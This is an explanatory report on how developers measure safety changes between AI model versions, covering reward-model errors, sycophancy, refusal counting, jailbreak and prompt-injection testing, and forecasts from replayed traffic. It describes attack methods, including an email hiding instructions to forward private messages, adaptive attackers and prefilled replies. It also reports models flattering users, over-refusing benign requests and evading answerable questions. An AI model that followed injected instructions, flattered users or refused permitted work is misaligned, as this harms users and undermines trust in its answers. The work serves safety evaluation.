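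Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward gave a worse result. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, but the attack success rate on the standard test fell from 29% to about 17%, so a developer who relied on that test would have accepted both models.

Other judges shared many of Jev's errors, so agreement between a training judge and a second judge is weaker evidence than it seems. Of 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed in an offline test, WildGuard also missed 16. In a separate human check of replies from two of the trained Llama models, Jev had passed ten replies that people labelled harmful, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol caught only one of them. Ten is a very small sample, and the two labellers often disagreed, so some of these replies may be borderline.

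### Scores that favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It is especially hard to detect with reward models, because the people whose preferences train them sometimes like it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. It also cites mixed evidence on whether models are sycophantic before any preference training, so human preferences may not be the only cause of sycophancy.

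Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether public reward models have learned this preference. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-*n* selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

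Even a modest lead in reward score can have a large effect on a model's replies. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction. The agreement rate rises to about 40% with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2.

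A shadow run using the same reward model would record each of these new agreements as a gain of 1 point. They would raise the mean and would not appear in the lower tail. To detect them, the developer needs a separate measure, such as a grader that counts how often each version endorses a user's false belief. That grader will also make mistakes, because people often imply a belief without stating it.

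### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how several favourable measurements can share one weakness. Since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers typically tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined several changes, including the added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

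The update then went through the company's usual review. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching mirroring and emotional reliance.

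The A/B test also looked good, but it was not independent of the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to earn better clicks. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test would have favoured a more agreeable model.

The main warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the favourable numbers. It began releasing the update on 24 April and began rolling it back four days later, after seeing early use and feedback.

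In a shadow run, a reward model trained on the same clicks would probably have scored the update as an improvement. Scoring the replies with only the older primary signal might have revealed the problem, if that signal really had been limiting flattery. A developer that combines several rewards in training should therefore check each one separately in a shadow run, because the combined score can rise while an important part of it falls.

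In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It also planned to change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and to give users more control over the model's personality.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a launch, and OpenAI committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement even when an A/B test looked good.

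## How is a change in refusal behaviour measured?

A developer can easily count how often each version refuses, but the total mixes correct refusals with needless ones, and these can change in opposite directions. Suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which a model should decline 1,000:

| Refusals | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 1,000 requests to decline | 900 | 700 |
| Among the 99,000 requests to answer | 100 | 300 |
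| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both versions refuse 1% of requests, but the candidate complies with 300 harmful requests instead of 100 and needlessly refuses 300 harmless ones instead of 100. The refusal rate stays the same because the 200 extra refusals of harmless requests offset the 200 fewer refusals of harmful ones.

A single accuracy score has the same weakness. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action or hold back when they should. A program that always went ahead would be right in 52.8% of cases, despite failing every case that called for holding back. The benchmark therefore reports the two errors separately. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

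### Recognising a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: a search for key phrases, a classifier trained on refusals, and a model grader. The phrase search takes the least compute but is the most prone to error. *SLDR* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, among them "cannot", "sorry" and "it's important to". This rule would count "You cannot make up for a missed tablet by taking two" as a refusal, although it is the right answer.

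A grader can follow a more sensible rule. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of dangerous biology requests, looks at whether the reply gives the substance of what the user wanted. A partial answer counts as compliance even if it comes with warnings, and generic or neighbouring information counts as a refusal. Here is how the two rules would label some replies to a user who wants a fake doctor's note to skip work:

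| Reply | *SLDR*'s phrases | *BioTIER*'s rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you feel rough. Here is your note", then a full note | Refusal | Compliance |
| "I can't invent a doctor's name, but here is the rest of the note" | Refusal | Compliance |
| An honest message asking the manager for a day off, with no comment | Compliance | Refusal |
| Some general remarks on how employers treat sick notes | Compliance | Refusal |

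The phrase search gets all four wrong if the aim is to learn whether the user obtained the fake note. But the *BioTIER* rule suits only requests that the model should decline. If the model answers only half of a harmless question because it treated the rest as risky, that is a mild over-refusal, but this rule would count it as compliance.

Using more labels helps show how refusal behaviour has changed. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates complete refusals, partial refusals, full answers and failures, meaning irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The single-letter replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found after fine-tuning would count as failures. The grader in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) labels a reply as harmful compliance if it contains useful harmful instructions, even if it also apologises.

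Researchers have checked some of these methods against human labels. On 50 replies to harmful instructions, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a phrase list recognised only 36% of the refusals, though it never labelled an answer as a refusal. A version of Llama Guard recognised 84%. Llama Guard normally labels text as safe or unsafe, so this probably works only on harmful requests, where a safe reply is usually a refusal. The patterns used in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 replies, but counted too many refusals rather than too few.

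The direction of the error therefore depends on the list and on how the model phrases its responses, which complicates comparisons between versions. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) had to add phrases such as "I am not allowed to" because Qwen models often used them, and its list works only for English. The measured refusal rate may also drop if the list contains "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the candidate starts using curly ones, even though the candidate refuses as often as before.

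Classifiers identify refusals more accurately than phrase matching. WildGuard labels refusals as well as harm, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that its refusal labels matched human labels on 96.3% of replies to 450 test prompts, against 90.0% for phrase matching. Many of the disagreements were over replies that asked for clarification or gave partial help, and the human labellers also disagreed with each other about these. Part of the remaining problem is therefore deciding what counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) addressed this by giving a model grader written criteria, with six rulings for awkward cases, and checking the grader on 100 replies before labelling thousands.

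Borderline replies may also become more common as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that more often does the safe part of an election request and offers alternatives to the rest. When asked for a voter-registration message, the model wrote one but changed a line that implied it might be too late to register. Labelling that reply only as "refused" or "complied" would miss most of what is good about it.

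Evasion can also look like an ordinary mistake. In a reading test for social bias, Sonnet 5's accuracy on questions with a clear answer was 72.4%, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributes almost the whole drop to the newer model choosing "cannot be determined" when the passage gave the answer. A refusal detector could easily miss this, so a developer who cares about excessive caution should also grade whether the reply answers the question.

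### Refusals that come from elsewhere

Some refusals come from a filter on incoming requests rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to several models. With Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 794 prompts before they reached the model, and the model refused another 790. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were labelled harmless in the test sets.

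A developer should report the combined refusal rate of the model and the filter, because users don't care which one refused. The shadow run should also log the source of each refusal, because the combined rate understates a change in the model. For example, if the model and the filter each produced half of Opus 5's refusals, and its successor wrote twice as many behind the same filter, the total would rise by only 50%.

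The scoring software can also show a change that didn't happen. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts a reply as a non-refusal whenever WildGuard's output lacks the expected refusal label, and doesn't log these failures separately. If a candidate's replies caused more of them, it would appear to refuse less.

### The fixed tests and their limits

XSTest is one of the older public tests and is still common. *Safety for Whom?* describes it as having 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, with the over-refusal rate being the share of safe prompts that the model refuses. The safe prompts tend to resemble dangerous ones, like the earlier question about killing a frozen process. OR-Bench-Hard also tests over-refusal. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used on their fine-tuned models, contains only unsafe requests and tests for the opposite error, which is failing to refuse them.

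Current models refuse almost none of the prompts in some of these test sets. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, the models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, which would be one to seven of the 250 safe ones. The rates on two similar sets, OKTest and CoCoNot, were 1.7% or lower. A test like this can still catch a candidate that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill", but the developer can learn almost nothing from a change from two refusals to four.

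The models still differ on harder sets. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that provoke refusals, the same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of requests. Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, although its filter caused nearly three-quarters of those failures. Refusal rates on the harmful sets ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%, so some evidently still leave room for a difference, although the paper describes these sets as near their ceiling.

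Developers' private tests can also saturate. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's harmful-request test saturated at 99.78% and treats refusals of benign requests as the real test. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, includes experimental, harder sets of both harmful and benign requests.

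The company's standard suite now covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, with harmful and benign requests in each. It also includes ambiguous requests and simulated conversations. Specialised tests cover particular fields in more depth. *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, has 141 prompts on biological research and a separate set of 15 control prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. The control set helps to show whether a model that rarely refuses researchers is being helpful or has stopped refusing altogether.

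### Sorting real requests

Requests in mirrored traffic don't come with labels, unlike the prompts in a fixed test. To apply the same method, the developer first has to label each request as one to answer, one to decline or ambiguous. People or a model grader can do this using a written policy. They need to read the whole prefix, because a request like "how long would that take?" can't be judged without the earlier conversation.

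The labeller shouldn't see either model's reply when labelling requests, because a refusal makes a request look more dangerous than it is, and a calm, useful answer makes it look more innocent. WildGuard can label the request, the refusal and the harm in the reply all at once, so it is safer to run it on the requests alone first and keep those labels unchanged.

The developer then counts the flips in each group. Take the example from the start of this section, and suppose the run also contained 1,000 ambiguous requests:

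| Request | Number | Only the candidate refused | Only the current model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer | 99,000 | 230 | 30 |
| To decline | 1,000 | 20 | 220 |
| Ambiguous | 1,000 | 60 | 55 |

The first two groups together have 250 flips in each direction, so McNemar's test on the combined data would find no difference between the versions. Within each group, however, the split is far too uneven to be chance. The ambiguous group has no right answers. A large shift there would mean that the candidate has a different threshold for refusing, and someone would have to read the replies and decide whether the new threshold is better.

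Mistakes in the request labels can distort the comparison because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If the labeller wrongly puts 1% of the 99,000 harmless requests in the "decline" group, that group will contain 990 harmless requests alongside the 1,000 harmful ones. A candidate that stopped refusing those harmless requests would then seem more dangerous, even though it had improved. People should therefore check the request behind each flip, again without seeing the replies.

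A change from refusal to non-refusal also isn't always harmful compliance, as the voter-registration message shows. For requests that the model should decline, Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not help with the harm. This is a better measure than the refusal rate for these requests because it also counts safe alternatives. It can't detect over-refusal, because a needless refusal also counts as harmless.

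### What Anthropic's version comparisons show

Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its safety tests in its Transparency Hub and fuller results in its system cards. Both compare new versions of Claude with their predecessors. The clearest example is a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The test consists of 61 harmful requests, such as to write malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as to check a website for weaknesses. Each version gets every request ten times.

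| Versions | Harmful requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 → Haiku 5.5 | 66.6% → 84.3% | 88.7% → 98.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | 76.60% → 92.37% | 97.33% → 91.55% |

Haiku, the smallest of these models, improved both at refusing malicious requests and at helping with permitted ones, so a model can get better at refusing without becoming less helpful. Sonnet 5 became much better at refusing malicious requests but worse at helping with permitted ones. The two updates would look similar from the first column alone.

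Running each of the 61 requests ten times gives less evidence than 610 independent tests would, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Haiku's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 17.7 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 11 of the 61 requests going from always answered to always refused. That is a large change, but another 61 requests might give a different result.

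Using equal-sized groups also makes the two errors look equally common. Suppose a coding service receives 1,000 security requests like those in the test, ten of them malicious. At the test's rates, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 1.6 more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 and fail to help with about 57 more permitted ones. That trade-off could still be worthwhile if the malicious requests are harmful enough, but judging it requires knowing the mix of traffic as well as the test scores.

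The comparison is valid only if both versions were run on the same test. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 gives Opus 4.8 a refusal rate of 95.24% on malicious coding requests. The later card for Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 89.42%, and says that updates to the evaluation changed earlier models' results. Opus 5 scored 89.00%. Comparing that with the older figure would suggest a drop of about six points, but on the same test Opus 5 was only 0.42 points below Opus 4.8.

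### With and without the system prompt

Anthropic runs many of its tests twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the prompt that Claude has on claude.ai. For Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, the choice reverses several results:

| Test | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, harmless replies | 97.71% → 96.65% | 98.29% → 99.20% |
| Single benign requests, refusals | 0.40% → 0.59% | 0.99% → 1.54% |
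| Child-safety conversations, appropriate throughout | 92% → 88% | 85% → 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, appropriate throughout | 74% → 63% | 82% → 90% |

Without the prompt, Sonnet 5 scored about a point lower on single harmful requests. Anthropic attributes this mainly to questions about illegal drugs, where the model's harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. With the prompt, it scored highest of the recent models tested. Over-refusal rose in both settings, mostly on questions about explosives, such as those about safety procedures. The drops in the two API conversation tests were small enough to be due to chance.

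The eating-disorder test shows a milder version of the same pattern. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to 95.64% of risky requests on the API, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. The company fairly calls this slightly lower, but the share of replies that failed rose by about 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36%. On claude.ai, the gap was within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 refused none of the benign requests.

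A candidate that has become worse on the API could therefore pass a shadow run that used only the chat product's prompt. If the developer sells both the chat product and API access, it should test both.

A new model version often comes with a new system prompt, so comparing the two products can't show whether the model or the prompt changed the refusal behaviour. Running each version with both the old and new prompts would separate the effects. This doubles the computing, so it may be sensible to do it only for the groups of requests where refusal behaviour changed.

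### Single requests and long conversations

Most refusal tests send one message and grade one reply. In Anthropic's longer tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics that policy experts wrote. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

Tests with single requests and tests with longer conversations can give very different results. On claude.ai, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 performed almost identically on single harmful requests about child safety, giving harmless replies to 99.96% and 99.89% of them. In the longer conversations, Sonnet 5 did 11 points better. Similarly, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 single harmful requests about elections, while in conversations through the API it behaved appropriately in 99%, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5.

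Single and multi-turn scores differ partly because a small risk at each turn adds up over a conversation. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the simulated user's repeated attempts and from failures that depend on earlier messages. In its suicide and self-harm tests, Anthropic checked whether Sonnet 5's replies still reflected an early sign of distress, such as a lost job, when later messages didn't repeat it. Sonnet 5 identified the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but acted on it less consistently.

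A shadow run with one reply per prefix can catch that last kind of failure, because a long prefix contains the early message. It can't test how the candidate responds to a user who adapts to its refusals, so the subjects where persistence matters most still need simulated conversations.

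## How is jailbreak susceptibility measured when ordinary traffic holds few attacks?

Most users never try to trick a chatbot, so mirrored traffic contains few attacks. A candidate could be much easier to jailbreak than the current version without this showing up in a shadow run, so developers collect or generate attacks separately and run them against both versions. The result depends heavily on where the attacks come from, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as a success.

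### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a harmful answer from the model, whereas in a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while working for the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the model to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

A model should decline the harmful part of a jailbreak, but it should ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's task. A prompt-injection test should therefore also record whether the model completed the task. Otherwise, a model that abandoned every task involving a suspicious email would appear to resist all these attacks, even though it would be a poor assistant.

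Not all developers define prompt injection the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override system or developer instructions, and "indirect" for instructions hidden in outside material. Anthropic's definition covers only the indirect kind, so the two companies' overall prompt-injection scores may measure different things.

### Why a random sample is not enough

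Suppose 20 of every 100,000 user messages are jailbreak attempts, and that 10% of them succeed against the current model and 20% against the candidate. A run of 100,000 prefixes would contain about two successful jailbreaks of the current model and four of the candidate, a difference that chance could easily produce. The developer would need roughly 200 attacks, or a million prefixes, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even then, if the scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies, the 20 successes against the current model and the 40 against the candidate would each be mixed with about 1,000 false alarms.

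Prompt injections are probably even harder to find this way. The ChatGPT sample in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) leaves out multimodal conversations, such as those with images, where attackers can hide instructions. When an agent's work is replayed with a simulator in place of the tools, the candidate will encounter an injected instruction only if the original record contained one or the simulator happens to generate one.

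A larger sample would still miss some attacks, because people wrote the logged ones for the current model. After the release, they will look for wording that works on the new model, and the logs can't contain that wording yet.

### Attacks found in traffic

The developer can instead search a much larger log with a safety scanner and replay only the attacks it finds. At the made-up rate above, ten million messages would contain about 2,000 attacks. Real people have tried these attacks, and they include recent ones that no researcher has catalogued. But the scanner finds only what it recognises, and a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the scanner. Because the attacks were selected, the collection also can't be used to estimate how common attacks are.

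How the developer picks attacks from the log can bias the comparison. Suppose the log contains 1,000 jailbreak prompts, each of which succeeds 10% of the time on both versions. About 100 will have worked on the current model when users sent them. If the developer tests the candidate on only those 100, about ten will work, and the attack success rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 10%.

| Prompts tested | Successes in the log | Current model, resampled | Candidate |
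|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The 100 that worked in the log | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Resampling both versions removes the misleading difference between them. When the current model answers the 100 prompts again, it also fails on only about ten, because most of the original jailbreaks succeeded partly by luck.

Resampling both versions can still favor the candidate. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts always work on the current model, a different 100 always work on the candidate, and no other prompt works on either. The versions are equally vulnerable. But if the developer keeps only the 100 prompts that work on the current model and resamples both versions, the current model will fail every time and the candidate never will. To avoid this, the developer should select prompts by reading only the requests, and include attacks that didn't work. Both versions would then fail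 on 10% of the 1,000 prompts.

Some bias will still remain, because attackers revise their prompts until one works on the model they are attacking. The bias is greatest in long conversations, where every message after the first responds to the current model's answers.

Other tests built from old failures have the same weakness. OpenAI's test for false statements uses conversations where users had flagged earlier models' errors. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, the blogger thezvi writes that this in theory gives any new model a small edge.

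### Fixed sets of attacks

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, so the developer can track results across many releases. It works well for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. OpenAI uses such regression tests to confirm that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

A high score on a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence that a model will resist new ones. Prompts from a public set can end up in training data, and a developer's private tests can overlap with training data too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its two prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they don't show whether the model can resist new kinds of attack.

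These sets also become too easy for newer models. Recent Claude models came close to the maximum score on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic therefore switched its main benchmark to a newer one from Gray Swan, which also covers coding and computer use. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

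The selection error can also be built into a fixed prompt set. For Astra, OpenAI collected jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity from attacker models that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models scored lower, which OpenAI says is expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data. That half helps test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attackers used in its training, but the comparison with older models is still unfair because both halves targeted those models.

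In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is so large that some of it probably reflects a real improvement. But if the tests used prompts written to beat older models, the real improvement is smaller than 32.5 percentage points.

### Attackers that adapt

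An adaptive attacker is usually another language model, which sends a message, reads the reply and changes its approach over several turns. It writes new attacks for each version, so the candidate gains no advantage from having different weaknesses. This holds only if the attacker gets the same number of attempts against both versions and hasn't practised on just one of them.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding it for prompts that made other models break higher-priority instructions. OpenAI then used those attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. One technique that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and mainly show that training can make a known attack much less effective.

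Attackers not used in training provide better evidence. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with multi-turn attackers that it describes as quite different from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. Its prompt-injection result is harder to interpret because GPT-Red was involved in both the training and the test. In that test, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

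The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in only six hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

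Neither the GPU search nor the six-hour attack shows how often real users succeed, because few users have that much skill or patience. The developer should repeat each adaptive test many times when comparing versions, because the attacker takes a different route on every run and one lucky run against the new version could look like a regression.

### Success within several attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

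1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 15, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. An attack that rarely works in a single reply can therefore be a serious weakness if the attacker can keep repeating it. OpenAI reports the opposite quantity in its multi-turn tests, where the model counts as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

The choice of *k* affects which differences the developer can see. With 15 attempts, a rise in *p* from 2% to 4% raises the attacker's chance of success from 26% to 46%. A rise from 20% to 40% raises it only from 96.5% to nearly 100%, so two weak versions look almost the same even though a single attempt succeeds twice as often against one of them. Reporting results for one attempt as well as for several is safer.

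The formula exaggerates the danger from simple repetition when it uses an average success rate and scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works in two out of 100 scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate is 2% per attempt, but 15 attempts break only 2% of the scenarios, not the 26% the formula gives.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts becomes more likely to succeed. If each of the first five attempts has a 2% chance of success and each of the next ten has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68%. Safeguards can limit the number of attempts. If the service suspended the account after three attempts, an attacker with a 2% chance each time would succeed only about 6% of the time, unless he opened another account. Rather than calculate the overall chance from the chance per attempt, the developer can make *k* attempts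 in each scenario and count the scenarios in which at least one succeeds.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Counting refusals is as unreliable for attacks as for ordinary requests, because a jailbreak can get the model to start answering and still produce something vague, wrong or harmless. Here is a made-up test of 100 attacks:

| Reply | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 60 |
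| No refusal, but no useful harmful content | 5 | 35 |
| Useful harmful content | 15 | 5 |

If the grader looks only for refusals, the attack success rate rises from 20% for the current model to 40% for the candidate. If it also checks whether the answer would help someone do harm, the rate falls from 15% to 5%. The candidate is safer, and it gives harmless replies to many attacks that the current model refused.

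The severity of each successful attack also matters, because a more capable candidate might comply with no more attacks than the current model but give much better instructions when it does. A grader should therefore score how specific and usable the harmful content is. A grader that doesn't know the subject could mistake confident-sounding nonsense for dangerous advice, or the reverse.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests have moved in this direction. Before launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the company replaced a test based on StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, with harder multi-turn attacks. The GPT-5.4 system card describes scoring replies by whether they complied with OpenAI's safety policies, while the GPT-5.6 card, from July, describes scoring them by whether they meaningfully facilitate harm.

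Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, then over 50 attempts it will report a successful attack in about 40% of scenarios, even if the model never produces a harmful reply. OpenAI acknowledges that using many attempts requires both the model and the grader to be robust. People should read the replies graded as harmful before the developer counts a scenario as broken.

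### What the version comparisons show

Anthropic's results for Haiku show one of the largest improvements in resistance to prompt injection. The first row below comes from Gray Swan's newer benchmark. The others come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models and ran 200 times in each of 54 scenarios.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |
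| Trained attacker on coding tasks, success per attempt | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| Trained attacker on computer use, success per attempt | 19% | Under 0.1% |

The 7.1% average combines very different rates for different kinds of task. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding cases, 4.0% of other tool-use cases, and 24.4% of cases where Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen. The last figure is the most relevant to a customer who wants an agent to browse the web. Anthropic tested the models without the extra protections in its products, so attacks on the full service should succeed less often.

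The two attackers' success rates against Haiku 5.5's computer use also differ widely. The trained attacker succeeds in under 0.1% of attempts, so it would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts less than 1.5% of the time, far below the benchmark's 24.4%. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap. But the attacker was trained on earlier Claude models, which probably made it better at beating Haiku 4.5 than Haiku 5.5, so the benchmark looks like the better guide to the remaining risk.

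Sonnet 5 improved at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic also reports that it resists misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6, with "a few minor regressions" when the system prompt was harmful or the reply was prefilled. In a prefilled reply, someone else writes the opening words and the model continues from them. Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect on those opening words. People using a chat app can't normally write the system prompt or the start of a reply, so even a large shadow run on chat traffic would probably miss both regressions.

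Sonnet 5 was also sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to a sympathetic explanation for a request, such as a claim to be doing authorised security testing. In the election cases Anthropic reviewed, the resulting replies gave no meaningful help with causing harm.

The evidence that GPT-5.5 was easier to attack than GPT-5.4 is weaker. For jailbreaks, thezvi reports a "slight regression". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that result in a chart without discussing it, so the claim rests on his reading of the chart. The card does give figures for prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. The share of these attacks that the model resisted fell from 99.8% to 96.3%, so the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

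In the GPT-5.6 card three months later, however, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the connector test, while GPT-5.4 still scored 99.8%. OpenAI gives no specific reason for the change, but it says that comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. So OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after launch, or it may have changed the test or the grader. The April figures are still a reason to investigate, but they don't establish a lasting regression.

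OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the version that answers without long reasoning, did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant against multi-turn jailbreak attacks. OpenAI calls the result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. The two models scored almost the same on the connector test, at 99.2% and 99.0%, so a developer who tested only for prompt injection would have missed the regression.

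## How well have replayed conversations predicted behaviour after release?

A harm rate from a shadow run is a forecast of what users will see. After release, the developer can check it by running the same graders on the new model's real replies. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study is the fullest published check of this kind. Its forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right but were less reliable about size. On the study's main statistical test, they did no better than assuming nothing would change.

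### The updates and the two baselines

Williams and colleagues took about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, which gave them three updates to predict. They simulated the first two updates retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Those outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026, one to three weeks after release.

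The simulation was compared with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline uses the old model's rate of misbehaviour as the prediction for the new one. The other baseline, Challenging Prompts, is a fixed set of real prompts on which earlier models did badly. OpenAI already reports scores on this set in its system cards. The set covers nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

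Failure rates on such hard prompts aren't forecasts for ordinary traffic. To turn them into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

Three points are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, and the line predicts poorly when a model fails none of the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of those about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

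### Predicting whether a harm will rise or fall

Nine categories and three updates give 27 cases in which both methods can predict a direction. The table shows five of them, with real and simulated rates per 100,000 replies:

| Update and category | Real rate | Simulated rate | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Which method was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1, hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% | Both |
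| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% | Simulation |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2, sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% | Neither |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4, extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Simulation |
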